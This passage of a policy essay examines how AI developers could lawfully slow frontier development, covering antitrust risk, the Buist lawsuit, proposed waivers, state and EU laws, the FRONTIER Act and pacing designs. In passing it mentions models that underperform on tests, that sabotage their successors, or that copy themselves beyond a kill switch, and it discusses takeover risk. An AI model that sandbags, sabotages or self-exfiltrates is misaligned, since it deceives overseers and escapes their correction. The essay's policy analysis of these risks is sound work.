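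Anthropic's decision in January will provide some further evidence, since Amodei has said that the company will postpone pretraining again if its security and alignment work has not progressed enough. If Anthropic extended the delay while Google kept releasing stronger models, that would put it at a competitive disadvantage and be hard to explain as a normal gap between training runs. Starting on schedule would be weaker evidence, because Anthropic might have met its standard or might have decided that it could not risk falling further behind.

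## Whether antitrust law lets developers agree to slow down

AI developers that agree to slow down together may be violating US antitrust law, which exists partly to keep competitors in a prisoner's dilemma. When two companies charge high prices, each can gain by undercutting the other, and customers benefit when they do. If the companies agree not to undercut each other, they have formed a cartel. The US Department of Justice offers immunity from prosecution to the first cartel member that confesses, much like the prosecutor in the story of the two prisoners. A joint slowdown by AI developers would have a different purpose from a cartel, but it could also be an agreement between competitors to limit competition.

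### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are usually illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without considering why the companies made them.

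Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court could treat a joint pause as a restriction of output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. The law firm Holland & Knight applies similar reasoning to slower development. In a September essay, Amodei suggested that developers might jointly limit their training compute, how they run training, or their use of AI to improve AI. Each limit raises its own antitrust questions.

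An agreement's legal risk also depends on its wording. According to Holland & Knight, a court would view a promise to slow down collectively very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second promise is legally safer, but it leaves every developer free to race, so it does little about the prisoner's dilemma.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so an industry could not exempt itself by arguing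 the opposite.

AI developers may have a better case than the engineers. As Felstead points out, an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the developers. Courts also sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to kinds of arrangements they have little experience with, and no court has much experience with pauses in AI development. A developer could therefore win, but perhaps only after years of litigation.

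### From shared tests to a joint pause

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines several ways developers could cooperate. The legal risk rises as developers give up more of their freedom to decide for themselves.

| Form of cooperation | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Testing each other's models for dangers | Low |
| Sharing reports of accidents and safety methods | Low, unless developers also share release dates or pricing plans |
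| Pausing alone under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Separate contracts with a common auditor that can trigger pauses | Significant, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
| A pausing agreement between developers | High, with a risk of per se illegality |
| A pause that the law requires | None from complying |

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic conducted joint testing in which each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's public models. Testing unreleased models would catch problems earlier, but it could also show a competitor what was coming to market.

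The four kinds of pause in the table come from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model failed would stop work on it. Other developers would then stop work on similar models until researchers had investigated the danger and the models met set safety thresholds.

In the version with a common auditor, each developer would sign its own contract with the auditor and make no promises to the others. It would agree to pause if its own model, or another developer's, failed the auditor's tests. Independent tests with fixed criteria would help developers argue that courts should judge the arrangement under the rule of reason. But one developer's failed test would still reduce another's output, as it would under a direct agreement.

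OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to artificial general intelligence and to start assisting it. Stopping competition could be a unilateral decision, which Section 1 does not cover, but the other developer would presumably have to consent to the assistance. Felstead concludes that carrying out the promise could therefore create an illegal agreement, although much would depend on the details.

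Courts have also refused to treat tacit coordination as a violation. If developers slowed down only because each feared setting off a race, as in a repeated game, and they never agreed to do so, the slowdown would therefore probably be lawful. But it would be fragile. Commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating would strengthen it, but Felstead notes that they would also help prove an agreement existed. Developers need these features more in a prisoner's dilemma than in a stag hunt, so the law hinders cooperation most where it is already hardest.

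Embedded evaluators avoid much of this problem, because a developer can admit them without consulting its competitors. If the evaluators published their findings, rivals would learn something about each other's pace without exchanging information privately. The evaluators' reports would still have to leave out commercial plans.

### The lawsuit over the September statements

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the plaintiffs are paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots and want to represent others nationwide. They argue that a slowdown reduces what subscribers get for their money, and that competitors are not allowed to "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

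The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

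The companies can answer these allegations by pointing out that supporting a slower pace is not the same as agreeing to limit output, and that the only specific promise Altman matched was to admit evaluators. No court appears to have ruled on the claim by early December. The lawsuit may discourage cooperation even if it fails, because developers now know that their public statements of support can be used as evidence.

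The plaintiffs want an injunction and treble damages, which are three times the harm they can prove. If a slowdown reduced the value of a $20 monthly subscription by 10% for a year, each subscriber would lose $24. With 50 million subscribers, the harm would be $1.2 billion and the damages $3.6 billion. A large developer could pay that, so the injunction, which would forbid the slowdown itself, might matter more.

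### The partial protection of an existing law

Congress has already relaxed the rules for some joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures, including in cases under similar state laws. Companies that notify the government can limit damages to the actual harm, which would be $1.2 billion instead of $3.6 billion in the example. If they win, they may recover their legal costs.

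Holland & Knight describe the NCRPA as only partial protection for a pacing agreement. The law covers activities such as experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research results, but it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or provision of a member's products. It also generally excludes restrictions on a member's other research, unless they are needed to protect proprietary information. Developers could therefore use the law to design safety tests together, but probably not to agree on what to do when a model fails them. Felstead adds that the protection applies to making or performing a contract, so informal cooperation may fall outside it.

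He suggests that Congress could amend the law to allow pauses that respond to specific dangers. Developers would have to agree on these pauses through a transparent process, with time limits and outside review. Courts would then judge such a pause under the rule of reason, which would improve the developers' chances but not guarantee that they would win.

### Ways to remove the legal risk

A protection that restrains only federal agencies leaves most possible antitrust plaintiffs free to sue. The Department of Justice can bring civil and criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones. State attorneys general can also sue, either under federal law on behalf of their residents or under their own states' laws. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases.

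| Route | Effect on federal agencies | Effect on states and private plaintiffs | Does it punish racing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department review letter | States the department's present intention | None | No |
| New agency guidelines | Explain how the agencies would judge cooperation | None directly | No |
| Executive waiver | Agencies promise not to sue | None, unless a statute provides a defence | No |
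| Amended NCRPA | Requires the rule of reason | Requires the rule of reason and can limit damages | No |
| Statutory exemption | Prevents the cases it covers | Prevents the cases it covers, including state cases if Congress says so | No |
| Legal mandate | Leaves no private agreement to prosecute | Leaves no private agreement to sue over | Yes, if it carries penalties |

A company can ask the Justice Department for a review letter before it acts. The department may answer that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. The department could change its mind even after a favourable answer. Felstead suggests that developers may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them more uncertain than before.

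Antitrust guidelines would apply to the whole industry. The Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines' "safety zones" included one for companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another for research partnerships if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for theirs. The leading AI developers would probably fail both tests if they all agreed to slow down, because a slowdown works only if few capable rivals remain outside it. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidance.

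A waiver that an agency issued on its own authority would only be a promise not to sue. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might offer more protection. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims. But the president would have to treat a slowdown as a national defence measure, and a government that regards speed as a military advantage would be unlikely to do so.

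Congress could give developers much stronger protection by exempting them from antitrust law, as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for exchanging "information or assistance" about the risks of frontier models. It would protect a developer that warned its rivals about a dangerous capability, but might not protect an agreement to stop training, which is neither information nor clearly assistance.

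A legal mandate avoids the antitrust problem because each developer would slow down to obey the law, without making a deal with the others. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that even the plaintiffs in *Buist* do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation.

None of these American measures would bind competition authorities abroad. A developer that sold its models in Europe would also have to consider European competition law.

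### Whether anyone had granted a waiver by December 2026

No antitrust waiver for a joint slowdown appears to have been in force by early December 2026, although an exemption had reached draft legislation. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier that year. The year-end defence bill was apparently not final at the beginning of December, since Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that lawmakers were still trying to add chip export controls to it.

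Developers had asked for different amounts of protection. Amodei's essay requested a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", which would not obviously cover a limit on development. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

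Regulators were sceptical of an antitrust exemption for safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law left enough room for safety cooperation and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, also argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

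These assurances are more relevant to shared tests than to a shared limit on the pace of development. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq notes that the statement doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate their pace, output or release dates. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance, but even favourable guidance would not bind the states. Democrats won the attorney general's office in five more states in November, and each new attorney general can decide independently whether to sue.

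On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether the law should treat an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. The new Congress might answer the question, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

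### What a waiver would change in the game

Suppose antitrust law reduces each developer's expected payoff from agreeing to slow down by K. In the illustrative prisoner's dilemma, a joint slowdown is worth 49 to each developer and a joint race is worth 37.5. If K is more than 11.5, both developers prefer a lawful race to an unlawful slowdown, as they would in a deadlock. A waiver that reduced K to zero would make both prefer the joint slowdown to the joint race again.

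An antitrust waiver would not make the slowdown stable, because racing would still be each developer's best move whatever its rival did. The waiver would let developers agree to slow down but wouldn't punish a developer for leaving the agreement, so it would move them from a deadlock back to the prisoner's dilemma they started in.

A waiver could help much more in a stag hunt. Once the developers can lawfully meet, inspect each other's work and confirm that everyone has slowed, none of them gains by leaving the agreement. The same is true in a repeated game if they value the future enough, because inspections let each developer respond quickly when another cheats. A waiver's usefulness therefore depends on which game the developers are playing.

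Developers could also try to supply the missing punishment themselves. If an exemption made their agreement an enforceable contract, a developer that kept its promise could sue one that broke it. In the illustrative dilemma, racing alone raises the racer's payoff by 32 and lowers its rival's by 40. If courts ordered full compensation, racing would therefore be unprofitable as long as the injured developer won more than 80% of the time. A review letter would probably not be enough, because a judge could still find the contract an illegal restraint of trade and refuse to enforce it. Even with an enforceable contract, developers that never signed could still race, and those that signed could cancel it if they all agreed.

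### The objection that a slowdown is a cartel

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. David Sacks had made a similar accusation, but the case against a joint slowdown does not depend on bad faith. If the leading developers all slowed, each could spend less on training, keep selling its current models for longer and worry less about a rival's next release. Subscribers would pay the same price for slower improvement. This would happen even if every executive sincerely feared a catastrophe. The *Buist* complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

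The rules could also weaken competitors outside the group. Economists call it "raising rivals' costs" when a company benefits from a burden that falls more heavily on others. A safety programme that cost $50 million a year would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earned $500 million, but only 0.1% of the revenue of one that earned $50 billion. The leading developers would also have the most expertise to offer officials writing the standards, and could steer the standards towards methods they already used. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

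The usual case against cartels assumes that the public benefits from more output. If faster development raises the risk of a catastrophe, some of the output that a slowdown prevents would have done more harm than good. This is a good reason to allow some limit on speed, but not a good reason to let the developers choose it, because they would profit from exaggerating the risk, even though they know more about it than anyone else.

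The design of the limit can answer part of the objection about competitors. Suppose the leader's capability is 10 and a challenger's is 8. A rule that makes both advance at the same slow speed keeps the leader 2 ahead. A ceiling of 10 that lasts until safety research catches up lets the challenger reach 10 too, as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing plan. If the leaders accepted a ceiling, that would be some evidence that they were not simply protecting their position.

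Legislators can also exempt smaller companies. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework that Anthropic published in June. Its federal rules would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. This would spare most start-ups the cost of complying. But if a cheaper training method allowed an exempt company to reach the frontier, it could keep advancing while the covered companies slowed down.

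A mandate from Congress is less open to the charge of private collusion than an exemption, because officials would set the limit and courts could review it. The industry could still gain control over the officials who are supposed to restrain it, a problem known as regulatory capture. The largest developers would lobby over every threshold, and antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together. Legislators could reduce the risk by giving smaller companies and consumer groups a formal role in setting the rules, publishing the evidence behind each threshold, and making the limits expire unless Congress renews them. But if developers know when a slowdown will end, they have less reason to comply as that date approaches.

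## Whether statutes could compel a slowdown

A law can compel a slowdown only if it limits how fast developers may advance. Most laws on frontier AI require developers to disclose what they are doing. The table compares two state laws, the European Union's AI Act, the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives. The bill's entries are based on PRIA's online summary, *FRONTIER Act*. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps used to train a model. Legislators use the number of operations as a rough measure of the model's power.

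| | Whom it binds | Limit or disclosure | How officials learn of a breach | Maximum punishment | How fast it can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53, California** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Disclosure | Developers' own reports and whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
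| **RAISE Act, New York** | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Disclosure | Developers' reports to a state office | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| **EU AI Act** | Developers that supply general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Disclosure, and a duty to reduce serious risks | Documents and the European Commission's own tests | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model after investigating |
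| **White House accord** | The six signatories | Internal controls and audits | Each company's own auditor | None | No deadlines |
| **FRONTIER Act (bill)** | Developers above thresholds for revenue and AI spending | Disclosure and audits, with suspension in an emergency | Annual audits, and assessments every six months for the largest developers | $10 million per violation per day, and ten years in prison, for defying an emergency order | Provisional orders within an emergency |

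### Rules that developers write for themselves

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer that departs from its own framework breaks the law, so a promise to slow down has some legal force if it is published in the framework. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and SB 53 would not have prevented this.

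Mowshowitz adds on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that a developer will, if necessary, give the state one document and follow another. He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for an unwilling company to game.

New York's legislature came closer to a real limit when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of those amounts. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York both require developers to publish safety frameworks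 and system cards, which report on a model's capabilities and risks.

Illinois's SB 315 also relies on disclosure. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would instead have the state approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and would give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. This would reward caution, but it would not slow developers who chose not to seek certification.

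The EU's law is the strictest of those already in force. The Commission can demand access to a model, test it, and order the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Such exclusion from the market can discourage developers from moving abroad. But the law regulates models supplied in Europe and does not limit how fast developers train them. A developer could train its next model in the United States, use it internally to build its successor, and face the Commission's strongest powers only when it wanted to sell something in Europe.

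### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with four layers of control. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says each company monitors its own models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoints an independent board committee to oversee the rest. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls the accord voluntary. The accord doesn't mention the speed of AI development, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

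An accord without penalties might still help developers in a stag hunt, who mainly need to know what their rivals are doing, but they would have to be able to compare the auditors' findings. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, so one company's clean report may mean something quite different from another's. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards. The accord also raises the possibility of legislation, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its text as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

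### What the fines are worth

The table shows how long a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year would need to earn enough to pay each maximum fine. The FRONTIER Act figure is for one violation that lasts 90 days.

| Fine | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary violation | $90 million | 16 hours |
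| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $900 million | 6.6 days |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

For a law to deter racing, the fine multiplied by the chance of punishment must exceed what the developer gains by racing. In the illustrative prisoner's dilemma, that gain was 32% of the prize. If the prize were worth one year of this developer's revenue, the gain would be $16 billion, and a state that caught half of all violations would need a fine of $32 billion. California would have to prove 32,000 separate violations of SB 53 to reach that sum. Even if every violation were caught, the EU's maximum fine would be less than a tenth of the gain.

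Fines on this scale could deter violations that bring smaller gains. If breaking a speed limit raised revenue by 10% for 90 days, the developer would gain about $1.2 billion. A fine of $1.5 billion would make that unprofitable if the regulator caught at least 82% of violations. But the EU law sets no speed limit, and the state laws' much smaller fines are for poor disclosure. A developer could therefore owe nothing for racing if it accurately reported that it was doing so.

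A fine set as a percentage of revenue grows with the company, but it falls more heavily on Google, whose parent earns most of its money from other products, than on a developer that sells only AI. It barely affects a developer with large investments and few customers. SB 53 has a related gap, because a company that spent billions on research but sold almost nothing would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold and escape most of the law's duties. The FRONTIER Act narrows this gap by setting its lower revenue threshold at $50 million over three years, together with at least $1 billion of AI spending.

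### The power to suspend development

The FRONTIER Act's strongest provision is its emergency power. According to PRIA's summary, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or limit the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. A provisional order could lapse after about 45 days. A final order would generally last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. The attorney general could ask a federal court to enforce an order, and the court would have to act quickly.

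Such an order could deter racing better than the fines that back it up. At $10 million a day, the fines for defying an order would take more than four years to reach $16 billion. But a court can order the developer to stop, and the people who wilfully defied the Secretary would risk prison. A suspended developer also loses its lead, which is why a chance of suspension just above 44% was enough to deter racing against a slow rival in the illustrative model.

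The bill would still not create a general slowdown. The Secretary could act only in response to imminent danger, so a developer could race for years without giving grounds for an order. An order against one company's model would also leave its rivals free to continue until their own models became as dangerous. The leading company would therefore have a reason to hide a dangerous capability, since revealing it would delay that company while its rivals kept working.

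Detection would also be slow for this purpose. Licensed verifiers would assess the largest developers at least every six months. If assessments were six months apart, a two-month sprint begun at a random time would have a two-in-three chance of ending before the next one, although the verifiers might discover it in the records afterwards. After an assessment, the developer would have 14 days to respond, and the report would reach the government within 30 days.

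The sponsors do not present the bill as a way to slow AI development. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Lori Trahan, its leading Democratic sponsor, promises to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". The power would also belong to a secretary whom the president can fire. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that President Trump dismissed the September calls for a slower pace and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". If developers expected his administration never to issue an order, they would see almost no chance of being punished.

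### A kill switch and a ban

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to WLRN, the Kill Switch Act's main requirement is that developers of advanced systems maintain ways to suspend them or shut them down, which could include cutting off users. An inspector could test this by ordering a drill. The bill would not slow anyone by itself, because a developer with a working switch could race as fast as before. But it would make a suspension order easier to carry out, except against copies of a model that a thief, or the model itself, had already placed on other computers.

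Only the proposal announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would directly order developers to stop. It would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence", which they define to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. It would also temporarily pause training above 10²⁵ operations and set prison terms for violators. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that threshold, so the pause would cover even training runs of that size.

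The compute threshold is much easier to police than the definition of superintelligence. A leading AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in theory, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At the practical rate, 10,000 of these chips would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. An inspector who knew how many chips a developer had and what it was using them for could tell whether a run was likely to cross the threshold.

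A developer could stay under the threshold and still advance. If training became three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations two years from now would match one that needs nine times as many today. A developer could also divide the work into several runs and claim that each produced a separate model. The FRONTIER Act prevents some of this splitting by counting major updates together with the original training, though it uses its threshold of 10²⁶ operations only to decide which models to regulate.

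### Four ways to set a pace

To slow development without banning it, Congress would need a quantity to limit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tentatively proposes four options, and Amodei's waiting period is a fifth.

| Design | What an inspector would measure | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause, with all computing power serving outside customers | Whether any chips are training models or doing internal research | Stockpile training data for use when the pause ends |
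| At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | How much computing power each activity uses | Pay a customer to generate training data, or disguise research as safety work |
| No AI research by models less than nine months old | When each model finished training and what it has worked on since | Describe capability research as something else |
| A cap on each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe | Independent assessors' estimates of the risk | Conceal problems or put pressure on the assessors |
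| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successor | How capable the model is and what staff use it for | Improve models in small steps, or use a model before its training officially ends |

The pause is the simplest option and needs the least preparation. Developers could still earn money by running existing models for customers, and any computing power customers did not use would sit idle. AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap. Researchers would continue to find more efficient methods by hand, so part of the delay might disappear when training resumed.

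The second option leaves 5% of computing power for making AI more capable. The group assumes that safety research would also produce capability gains worth another 5%. Gan found that a safety requirement on its own led developers to race harder. Combining it with a 70% minimum for customers makes that response impossible.

It also spares the regulator from deciding which research counts as safety, which is often unclear even to the researchers. The developer would instead have to publish the code and results of everything in the 25% share, with a few exceptions. If it used that share to make its models more capable, it would pay the whole cost and its rivals would get the benefit. But developers would be reluctant to publish anything that revealed their best methods, so they might do safety research on unrepresentative systems. AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a share of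 5% and raising it once the rules work.

The customers' share is easier to abuse. An outside company could use a model to generate training data and sell it back to the developer, so serving customers would become a way to do research. The proposal would forbid developers from buying such data or training on customers' conversations, and auditors would have to check compliance with both bans.

Fixed shares may also delay development at the wrong time. The group estimates that most of the delay comes while models are still relatively weak, but time is more valuable later, when the systems are more dangerous and could help more with safety research. Officials could tighten the shares as capability rises if they could measure it reliably. But a developer could train a model to underperform on the tests, although inspectors might expose this by training the model further on the tested tasks.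 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for self-improvement are also getting harder to measure.

The risk cap comes closest to limiting what a regulator wants to control. A developer that found its model sabotaging the model's successor could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing the model, but under a fixed compute share it would get no credit for doing so. In the group's example, each of three companies may run a risk of about 1% per month. If those risks were constant and independent, the chance of an AI takeover would reach 40% after about 17 months, the figure the group thinks the United States might achieve while staying ahead of China. Over 30 months, the cap would have to be about 0.6% to keep the total at 40%. No assessor can currently distinguish 0.6% from 1%, and companies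 would push for the estimate that let them continue. The group itself objects that an official could punish a company they disliked by using a biased estimate that nobody could disprove.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's November essay set out five principles for a federal law. The first three are risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, developers would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and before releasing one. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

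The fourth principle is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During that period, developers could use a much more capable model for safety work but not to help advance the next frontier models. The fifth principle would stop developers from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. An agency would set those levels, and the essay proposes no figures for them. Only the fourth principle therefore has a number that Congress could put in a statute now.

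The effect of a required wait before using a new model would depend on how much the model speeds up research. Suppose a developer has just finished a new model and would need 180 days to build the next one using its old model. If the new model doubles the speed of the work, a developer that uses it at once needs only 90 days. Under a 90-day wait, the developer does half the work with the old model and the other half with the new one in 45 days, for a total of 135 days.

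| Rule | Days to the next model if the new one doubles research speed | Days if it quadruples research speed |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 90 | 45 |
| 14 days, Anthropic's own rule | 97 | 56 |
| 60 days | 120 | 90 |
| 90 days | 135 | 113 |
| Nine months, the AI Futures rule | 180 or more | 180 or more |

Anthropic's 14-day rule hardly slows development when the new model doubles its pace. A 90-day wait multiplies the time between models by 1.5 in that case and by 2.5 in the faster case, so it slows development most when self-improvement would otherwise be fastest. AI Futures Project sees this as a political advantage of its own age limit too. People who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid should expect the rule to slow development only a little.

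By the same figures, a developer that ignored a 90-day wait would save 45 days on each model when research speed doubled, and would be three months ahead after two models. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so that lead could be decisive, and a $1 million fine would not deter a developer from seeking it.

A breach could also be very hard to detect. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to a June statement by the company quoted in Freedom Bunker. An engineer could break the rule just by choosing the newer model for an ordinary task, so an inspector would need logs showing which model did which work. The exemption for safety research creates another loophole, because a better method for training a safe model may also train a stronger one. And if the wait applied only to a "much more capable" model, a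 developer could avoid it by releasing five small improvements, none of which qualified, and using each to build the next.

Some critics think even a perfectly enforced wait would be too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports safety experts' objections that Amodei's proposal would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and Casar answered the essay by renewing his call for a ban. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticized the plan from the opposite side, Freedom Bunker reports, arguing that the regulator is its single point of failure and that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off.

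### How much access evaluators have received

Nearly every design depends on someone inside the company who can read its logs. In September, Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators "employee-like access". According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they are meant to check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.

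CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October Anthropic had given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic could not veto their findings, but it could require narrow redactions, and METR could publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covered.

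Other evaluators received less access. Anthropic planned three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest could publish only with its approval. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, began in that tier by reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, although a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

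These limits matter more for some laws than for others. An evaluator could check a waiting period without knowing a model's architecture, as long as the logs were complete. Checking that 70% of computing power went to real customers would be harder without customer data, because inventing a customer is one of the simplest ways to cheat. Six people could review only a small fraction of what thousands of AI agents do. AI Futures Project suggests that AI systems could help auditors, and notes that a developer could let an AI system inspect secret material and then erase the system's memory.

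The best public test of what an outsider can report came from another METR project. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the project was separate from the embedded programme and began well before it, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

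This is a serious reason, and it applies to any law that relies on published evidence, but much less to a confidential report to a regulator. The FRONTIER Act would give officials unredacted copies and exempt them from freedom of information requests, so the government could see information hidden from rivals. The rivals would have to trust the government's word that everyone was complying.

An outsider can also disagree with a developer about whether it has reached a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic decides what follows from such a disagreement when the policy is voluntary, but under a law with capability thresholds,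 how the disagreement was resolved could determine whether the company had to stop work.

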